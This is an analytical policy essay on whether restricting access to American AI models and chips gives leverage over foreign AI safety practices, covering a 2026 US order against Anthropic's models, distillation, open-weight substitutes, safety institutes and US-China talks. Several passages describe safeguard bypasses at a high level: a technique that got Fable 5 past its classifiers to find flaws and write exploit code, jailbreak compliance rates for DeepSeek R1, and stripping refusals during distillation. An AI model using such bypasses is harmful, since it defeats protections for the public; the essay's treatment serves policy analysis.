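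Foreign developers want American models for different reasons. Some build products on them, as the Swedish coding company Lovable does. Others use them to write software, or train their own models on the outputs. A supplier gains influence over a company that builds products on its model, but a company that trains on the model's outputs may soon compete with the supplier. Chinese laboratories stand to gain a great deal from this kind of training, but an American company can hardly offer it as a reward for good safety practices.

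### Companies that shut out Chinese customers

OpenAI never officially sold its service in China, but many Chinese developers used it through its API. In June 2024 it told them that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai were offering free credits and technical help to developers who switched to their models. OpenAI had set no conditions under which those developers could stay, so they could only choose which supplier to use next.

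Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred companies anywhere in the world from its models if owners based in China or another restricted region held a majority. Chhabra (2025), who runs Anthropic's national security work, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that it was the only frontier developer to do this, and presented the ban as putting American security ahead of sales. A Chinese-owned developer in Singapore could gain access only by changing owners, so the ban gives it no reason to test its models or publish a safety framework.

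A ban also leaves the supplier knowing less about who uses its models and how. When customers obey it and leave, Anthropic loses its contract with them and its view of their work. Customers who ignore it have to hide who they are. In mid-June 2026, Anthropic complained to American senators that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it had detected, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and wants Congress to act, so its accusation calls for some caution. If the accusation is right, Alibaba was still collecting Claude's answers in bulk nine months after the ban.

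Distillation is also a poor way to spread safety practices. A developer can discard the refusals before training on a model's answers. Many of Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model, so training on its answers does not copy them. Letting Chinese customers back in would at least attach a real name and a contract to each account, but it would not prevent distillation, since legitimate accounts can collect answers too.

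### The American curbs of June 2026

Companies made those decisions themselves. In June 2026 the US government made one for Anthropic. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, called it the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

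- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.
- **12 June:** The government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.
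- **26 June:** The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. On this evidence, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already get from other models, including a Chinese one.

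Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, defended the order, saying it was meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, replied that the government had overstated the danger and that the ban did not address the real cyber risks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests instead that Washington may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request fits a general worry about powerful models better than a policy aimed at foreigners.

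The order did change a developer's safety practices, but the developer was American. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. It sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets past them usually unlocks something of little use to an attacker. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique unlocked only harmless requests of this kind. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts but also blocks ordinary coding work more often.

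Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. Some of this extends cooperation that began nearly two years earlier. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale measures what the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

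Washington had the four conditions for leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic needed its customers and its foreign engineers. There was a specific fault to fix, although the original letter did not describe it. The government had shown it would withdraw access, and it restored access within three weeks. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards. No foreign developer was in Anthropic's position, because none could do anything to get the order lifted.

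Anthropic disagreed that the order was a sensible way to enforce safety. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

### How allies reacted

The order treated NATO allies and China alike. It came as the European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). European officials had long worried that Washington might have a "kill switch" for American technology, and the order showed them that it did. The European Commission accepted that powerful models needed controls but objected to discrimination against trusted partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode showed that Europe needed "technological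 sovereignty" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with a strong interest in publicising the quarrel, but the Commission's spokesman said much the same to Euronews.

Some American and allied specialists also objected. Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

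In Britain the cut-off strengthened an argument against putting safety first. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised British regulation for favouring safety over building competitive AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the central question for national security was the country's own AI capability. Neither statement changed a rule, but a government that fears being cut off has a new reason to hurry its own developers, and Washington is in a weaker position to ask for caution if it caused that fear.

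Domestic AI programmes that the order caused are harder to find. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years and triple the data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. South Korea's national competition to build Korean-language models also predates the order. In April, Chatham House had already blamed American unpredictability for the growth of such projects. The June order gave their supporters a better argument, but most of the projects had already started.

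Some proposals would bring American AI companies to Europe instead of replacing them. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). AI Frontiers proposed that Europe build data centres for American laboratories, which are short of computing power, so that a future cut-off would be expensive for American companies. European businesses had been moving closer to American suppliers even as their governments talked of independence. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* notes that the French defence company Thales signed a cloud partnership with Google in May.

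If Europe switched to a European developer, the obvious choice would be Mistral, which scored far below Anthropic in the July safety index. The EU would have more legal power over Mistral than the US government ever had, but it would be starting from weaker safety practices.

### Chinese open-weight models as the substitute

Chinese models were the cheapest alternative and the quickest to adopt. OpenRouter, an American service, lets users switch between more than 400 models and counts the tokens, or fragments of words, that each model processes. At the start of 2026 Chinese models handled less than half as many tokens as American ones. In the last week of June they handled 25 trillion tokens, 78 per cent more than American models and over twice as many as at the end of May.

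Several things besides the June order could explain this. Chinese models had already passed American ones several times since February. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and it ranked fifth among about 500 models in one set of tests. Price also mattered a great deal. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi, and its chief executive said that this and other measures had nearly halved its AI spending.

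OpenRouter's data also make the change look larger than it is. Most of its users are engineers who can switch models in minutes, and low prices encourage people to use more tokens. At DeepSeek's price, 25 trillion output tokens would cost about an eighth as much as 14 trillion at Fable 5's price.

Spending data show a smaller shift. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Among customers that spent money on AI, the share paying a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Ramp's figures also include businesses that use the platforms for American open models, so the share using Chinese models must be lower.

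Chinese companies saw a marketing opportunity in the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the first trading day afterwards, and its shares rose more than 30 per cent that day. The company announced that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Chinese supply is not guaranteed either, because a laboratory can keep its next model private, and Beijing has discussed limits on foreign access. In May, Anthropic claimed in *2028* (2026) that Chinese laboratories were already starting to keep their best models to themselves. Customers who have downloaded GLM-5.2 will still have it, but they may not get its successor.

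### Which safeguards travel with the weights

A company that switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded model loses most of Anthropic's safeguards. The new model comes only with the safeguards its developer built into the weights.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works, though users can sometimes trick it | Travels, but the user can train it away |
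| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Travels, but the user can train the material back in |
| Classifiers that block requests | Check requests and answers | Stay behind unless the new host runs its own |
| Records and monitoring | The supplier can look for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Closing an account | Takes minutes | Impossible |
| Repairing a flaw | Reaches every user | Reaches only those who install the new version |

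The built-in safeguards of Chinese models have often been weak. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic cites these figures, which describe a 2025 model, to argue for a larger American lead. It also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did. Moonshot later removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, which is a sturdier, though partial, safeguard because it works inside the weights.

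Many businesses pay a platform to run a Chinese model for them instead of downloading it. Ramp counts these payments. The platform can add classifiers and keep records. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that Microsoft was among the companies considering how to offer Chinese models. An American host could apply American safety rules to a Chinese model's users, but it would have no influence over how the Chinese laboratory tests its next model.

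Cheap substitutes may also affect safety at American companies. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that low-priced open models could force American developers to cut prices, invest less and neglect safety work. There is no estimate of this effect yet, and the price gap between open and American models was already large before anyone restricted Fable 5.

### What withholding can achieve

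The best reason to withhold a model is that someone might do harm with it. In April Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This benefit does not require influence over any foreign developer, but it is temporary because open-weight models acquire similar hacking skills within months. Defenders who were denied access in June lost part of that time. The EU was negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency when the order arrived, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

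Withholding models can also slow copying. DeepSeek researchers estimate that distillation keeps Chinese models months closer to the frontier, so blocking it should matter more than blocking ordinary customers. A ban on Chinese ownership helps a little by making bulk accounts harder to open. Finding the remaining distillers depends on monitoring how accounts behave rather than checking who owns them.

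Anthropic also believes that tighter chip controls and less distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this lead would increase American influence over AI safety in China and elsewhere. This argument has the same weakness as McGuire's argument for maximum pressure, since a laboratory that falls behind may hurry more. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. People who see the gap that way are likely to make catching up their first priority.

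Access is more promising as a reward for allies. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually received Mythos through Project Glasswing. Demand for access was clear in June, when allied representatives at the G7 summit in France asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron discussed the idea with other leaders and technology executives two days later.

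Such a scheme could require partners to protect their accounts, share information about attacks and report accidents. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab warned that if the United States acted alone, it might gain leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. A published list of conditions would reduce that risk, because partners would know how to keep their access.

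### Whether anyone abroad changed a safety practice

Neither Anthropic's account of the June episode nor the coverage of it by Nolan, Gordon, Bertuzzi and KrASIA describes a foreign developer that changed its safety practices to gain or regain access to a model. Allied governments asked for exemptions, businesses looked for other suppliers, and Chinese developers advertised. A developer might have quietly improved its testing in the hope of better treatment, but the restrictions gave it little reason to. OpenAI restricted access by location, Anthropic by ownership and the US government by nationality, none of which a developer can change by making its models safer.

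Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro do not fit either. Anthropic would still have refused Moonshot as a customer, however harmless its model had become.

Conditional access to models is untested as leverage over foreign developers that a supplier is willing to serve, such as Mistral or the South Korean laboratories. A supplier could offer such a developer early use of a model like Mythos to find weaknesses in the developer's own systems, on condition that the developer published its tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would get help protecting its weights, the supplier could check whether the tests had been published, and either could end the arrangement within a day. The offer would be worth most in the first few months, before the developer could download a model nearly as good.

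## How safety institutes abroad came about

In 2024, some of the analysts who proposed trading chips for safety rules also wanted the buying countries to found AI safety institutes. Governments founded about ten between November 2023 and February 2025, while the US government was deciding which countries could buy American chips freely. If supplying or withholding American technology changes what other countries do about safety, the effect might show in where and when these institutes appeared.

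### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit focused on severe risks from the most advanced models, and Britain's decision to invite China was controversial. Britain built its institute out of an existing taskforce on frontier AI and planned to test, for example, whether models made it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the later institutes, including China's, to this summit.

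Japan opened an institute in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul that May, eleven governments agreed that their new agencies would share information and research (Hemmadi 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*). Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November, the same month the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. France and India announced national institutes in January 2025, a few weeks before a summit in Paris, and China presented its counterpart at that summit.

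Nearly every institute dates from around the time of a summit or a network meeting. Governments like to have something to announce at such events, and an institute also gave a country someone to send to the technical talks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that governments that followed Britain in founding safety institutes often had British help, and that several institutes, including the American one, use Britain's Inspect software. Canada signed an agreement with Britain in May 2024, before the Canadian institute existed, that let its future staff use British compute and go on exchanges with British colleagues. Britain did supply scarce computing power for safety work in this case, but to testers rather than AI developers, and Canada had already decided to found its institute.

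The later institutes copied the earlier ones less closely. Canada, France and India divided the work among existing organisations instead of creating a new agency. When France and India announced their institutes, neither mentioned that advanced AI might become hard to control, one of the main worries at Bletchley Park.

### Institutes and access to chips

Under the Diffusion Rule, Singapore and Kenya were both in the capped group, and so was India.

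| Treatment under the Diffusion Rule | Members of the network | Institutes outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea | |
| Mixed | European Union (10 of 27 member states unrestricted) | |
| Capped | Kenya, Singapore | India |
| Barred | | China |

Of the eighteen unrestricted countries, fifteen belong to the network directly or through the EU. Outside the EU, only two of roughly a hundred capped countries do. A defender of generous supply could cite these numbers as evidence that countries with easy access to American technology take safety more seriously.

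The order of events makes it hard to believe that American chip controls led these governments to set up safety institutes. The network of institutes first met two months before Washington published its caps on chip exports. Until then, companies from Singapore or Kenya could import advanced chips without an American licence, as companies from Japan or France could, so Washington could not make a licence conditional on setting up an institute. A few governments may have expected tighter rules and hoped that an institute would count in their favour. Singapore was a founding member of the network, but it still received a cap in January 2025 and a licence requirement in November 2026.

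None of the known terms of the Gulf licences required the UAE or Saudi Arabia to set up a safety institute, and neither country has joined the network.

Selection is the larger problem with the comparison. Wealthy allies with good universities were likely to receive chips freely, and likely to found an institute whatever the chip rules were. The Commerce Department also produced both lists, since it wrote the Diffusion Rule and hosted the meeting in San Francisco. Its officials had reasons to favour the same friendly governments both times.

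Countries whose access changed are more informative, though there are few of them. Supporters of wider exports warned in 2024 that India might leave international safety work if Washington restricted its access to chips. India announced its institute in the same month the rule capped its access, and hosted the next global summit in 2026. Singapore and Kenya were still members of the network in July 2026. Washington abandoned the caps before they took effect, so none of the three ran short of chips because of them. But the announcement alone did not drive any of them away, and the approaching summit explains the timing of India's institute better than the chip rules do.

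### Staff, legal powers and early access

An institute affects a company's safety practices when the institute finds a problem with a model and the company is required or willing to act on it. Finding problems takes skilled testers and access to the model, preferably before release, while the developer can still delay or repair it.

Britain's safety institute has the strongest team. Now called the AI Security Institute, it had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff in mid-2025, according to Singer and colleagues. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting engineers to government for less than companies would pay.

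But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it one. The leading laboratories have voluntarily let it test their models. They get free work from good testers, and perhaps some goodwill from a government that might otherwise regulate them.

The American body also relies on agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the body later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed three more, which provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that the government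 may also assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions let testers see what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

The American centre belongs to the government that can also restrict a company's exports, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, so its requests have more force than its contracts suggest. An Associated Press story from November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. According to the PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. In June a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal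 AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The EU's AI Office is different because it enforces a law. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the companies. Europe's leverage comes from its customers, because a developer that wants to sell to them has to accept the rules, wherever its chips come from. A model that an American company shares only with American organisations may never be subject to the Act.

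### Britain loses its early access for 17 days

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said Washington wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and gave this reason for the US going first: "Because they're American companies".

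Anthropic had already kept its new Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to some American organisations. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), presents this as part of a softer American line on international safety work. Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

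Britain lost access to new American models even though it was an ally with unrestricted chips, was the first government to found a safety institute, and had the best-funded testers. The United States asked Britain for nothing in return, so the episode is weak evidence about whether denial works as a bargaining tool. The direct effect was that for 17 days American developers had one fewer outside tester looking for faults in their new models, and lost whatever it would have found.

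Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on privileged access, which it can no longer count on. They propose that it help British companies become trusted testers, with Inspect as their common tool, and lead research on hard problems such as verifying what an AI developer has done. They think it could be an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. An institute that sets the methods others use can influence developers without seeing every model first, but this influence depends on companies caring about the results.

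Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two institutes will share information on frontier risks, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. The two governments could hardly have prepared the agreement in two days, so the American request probably did not cause it. But it gives each government a source of information that does not pass through Washington.

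### Testing without early access

An institute without early access can still test a closed model after release, much as a paying customer could. It sees the model with the safeguards running, and any fault it finds is in a model the public is already using.

Open-weight models are easier to study. In late September the British institute could examine the leading Chinese open models without asking anyone, but in practice it needed Washington's agreement to see a new American model early. Testing an open model after its release can't prevent that release, but the results can alert other governments and embarrass the developer into doing better next time.

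Smaller institutes depend on what the larger ones share. Within the network, the larger institutes have mostly shared methods and joint testing exercises rather than early copies of models, because the companies that develop the models decide who receives them.

### The network drops "safety" from its name

By the end of 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the network had all removed the word "safety" from their names. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in early 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the American institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its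 functions. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) and the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* both describe a new focus on the science of testing. Britain became the coordinator. The United States, the first chair, had committed $11 million to the network, but $3.8 million of that was in doubt because it was to come through the US foreign aid agency, which the administration had largely dismantled.

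The changes in Washington followed an election, and the chip rules had no visible part in them. More of the work continued than the new names suggest. The number of developers with American testing agreements grew from two to five after the first change of name. CAISSI also works with private companies on new tests, including a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

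In July 2026 the network still had its ten original members. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) announced a first joint document on best practice in evaluation after a meeting in Seoul. Common methods help small institutes, which can run tests that others have already checked and compare results with them.

The network gained a larger role on paper in November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national leaders and nine companies that promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also promised to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which would help the institutes that cannot see models early. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices".

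That last phrase lets a company carry on as before. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. Neither the United States nor China did. Mistral, which came last in the July safety index, signed without anyone offering it chips or models in return.

### China's counterpart

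China signed the declaration at the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and sent representatives to Seoul, but it was not among the governments that agreed there to build a network of institutes. It was not listed as a member in San Francisco either, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

It is unclear why China was absent. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports theories that observers were discussing in private. Chinese ministries may have been slow to create a kind of body they had no model for, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

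On 11 February 2025, beside the Paris summit, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its organisers called it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Eight institutions founded it:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
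- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

The last of these has little history in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent industry so that safety researchers do not dominate.

The group is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its published address and telephone number. Its best-known figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the main public spokesperson. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about a species "many times more powerful than we are", it would eliminate them. These people have good access to officials and were worried about extreme risks before the association existed.

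The association mainly represents China in talks with other countries and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though several members do. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs it, but its exact standing is unclear. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

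Its founding document proposes that the United Nations lead on governance while safety institutes exchange good practice. It also calls for scientists and governments to agree on early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. This language is stronger than what France or India used in about the same month, and closer to Britain's original concerns.

### Exclusion or domestic initiative

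Chinese researchers had wanted an AI safety institute for some time, and several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Shanghai opened a local body that month, and Beijing opened another in September. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes the two competing to become the national institute. Other Chinese institutions were already testing models and writing standards, as IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* documents.

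Domestic rivalry explains the association's form well. A coalition let the government avoid choosing a winner, and it cost almost nothing. But the plans sped up just after the Seoul summit, where other governments agreed to build a network without China, so exclusion may have encouraged them. Exclusion would also explain why the new body's job was almost entirely to talk to foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues think official support came mostly from wanting to take part in international discussions. Neither they nor DigiChina cites the chip controls as a motive.

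American restrictions probably made it harder for Americans to work with the association, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of its eight founders, went on the Entity List a month after the launch. Singapore had worked with the academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and the British institute had also approached Chinese organisations.

Singer and colleagues see the association as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between rival countries without a treaty, provided they suit each country's interests. Founding a body is fairly weak evidence of that, because a government can do so to gain a seat in international talks without changing anything at home. Singer and colleagues admit that the association had not yet produced safety rules for Chinese developers. They suggest that the association's members might have influence, citing the official summary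 of an April 2025 meeting of the Party's leadership, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Many other advisers and events could have prompted that wording. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* doubted that the association would soon take on a role like that of the British and American institutes.

It has remained a place for meetings. In July 2025 it held the first full session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

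Meanwhile, Beijing set up an organisation independent of the network. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity* notes that no major Western economy joined. Developing countries can now get help with AI governance from a body in which China has the most influence.

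Specialists from both sides still meet. Two days later the association held a closed workshop in Shanghai on testing frontier models, with more than 70 participants. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that they included members of delegations from Britain, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which all belong to the network that China has not joined. The participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards.

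## What the United States and China agreed on AI safety while controls changed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, and their presidents have made announcements about AI safety at four meetings since. In that time Washington tightened its chip controls, loosened them and tightened them again. If denying chips increases leverage, Beijing should have promised more on safety when chips were harder to get, or traded promises for chips. If it reduces leverage, Beijing should have pulled back from the talks when Washington tightened the rules.

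| Meeting | American controls at the time | What the governments reported on AI safety | How binding | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Best chips barred, weakened H20 legal | An exchange of views | No commitments, no joint statement | China objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | The same; limits on high-bandwidth memory followed in December | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | No trade reported |
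| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | H200 open to licensing since January | A government dialogue on AI | Agreement to talk | Discussed briefly, if at all; no trade reported |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | H200 licensed but blocked by Chinese customs; renting abroad legal | A November dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Matching statements that do not define an incident | No trade reported |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Limits on foreign rentals announced three days earlier | United States: "minimum guardrails", and humans in military AI decisions. China: AI must stay under human control | Spoken remarks that the Chinese readout only partly matches | H200 still the best chip China may buy |

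### Geneva and the nuclear statement

McGuire cites the Geneva meeting as evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to catch up with the United States. He says Washington sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account and adds that the two sides expected different conversations.

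According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led a U.S. delegation of White House, State and Commerce officials. The head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation, but Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration also attended. The industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration oversee much of China's testing and registration of AI models, so the delegation included officials who could have discussed safety. Neither government has published what the delegates said.

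Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers an explanation more favourable to Beijing. China seems to have treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier treated climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. That would explain why Beijing put its foreign ministry in charge and raised its main grievance.

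In their statements on the Geneva talks, the United States complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and China objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement, and the talks produced none. Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected any exchange of chips for safety commitments, so the talks don't show what China would have promised in return for chips.

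Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this statement to the Geneva talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the statement was not a formal agreement, because each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

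Under the statement, AI could still help to detect an attack or recommend a response, provided a person gave the order. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Concordia AI, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for almost two years. Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about resuming the talks and more interested in chip controls. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also dates the standstill to the change of administration. Fudan is a Chinese state university and has reason to blame Washington, but McGuire, who supports tight controls, writes that the Chinese government had "long sought" a dialogue on AI safety.

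### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and withheld it from the public. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Dario Amodei refused. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, concern about AI then grew in both governments.

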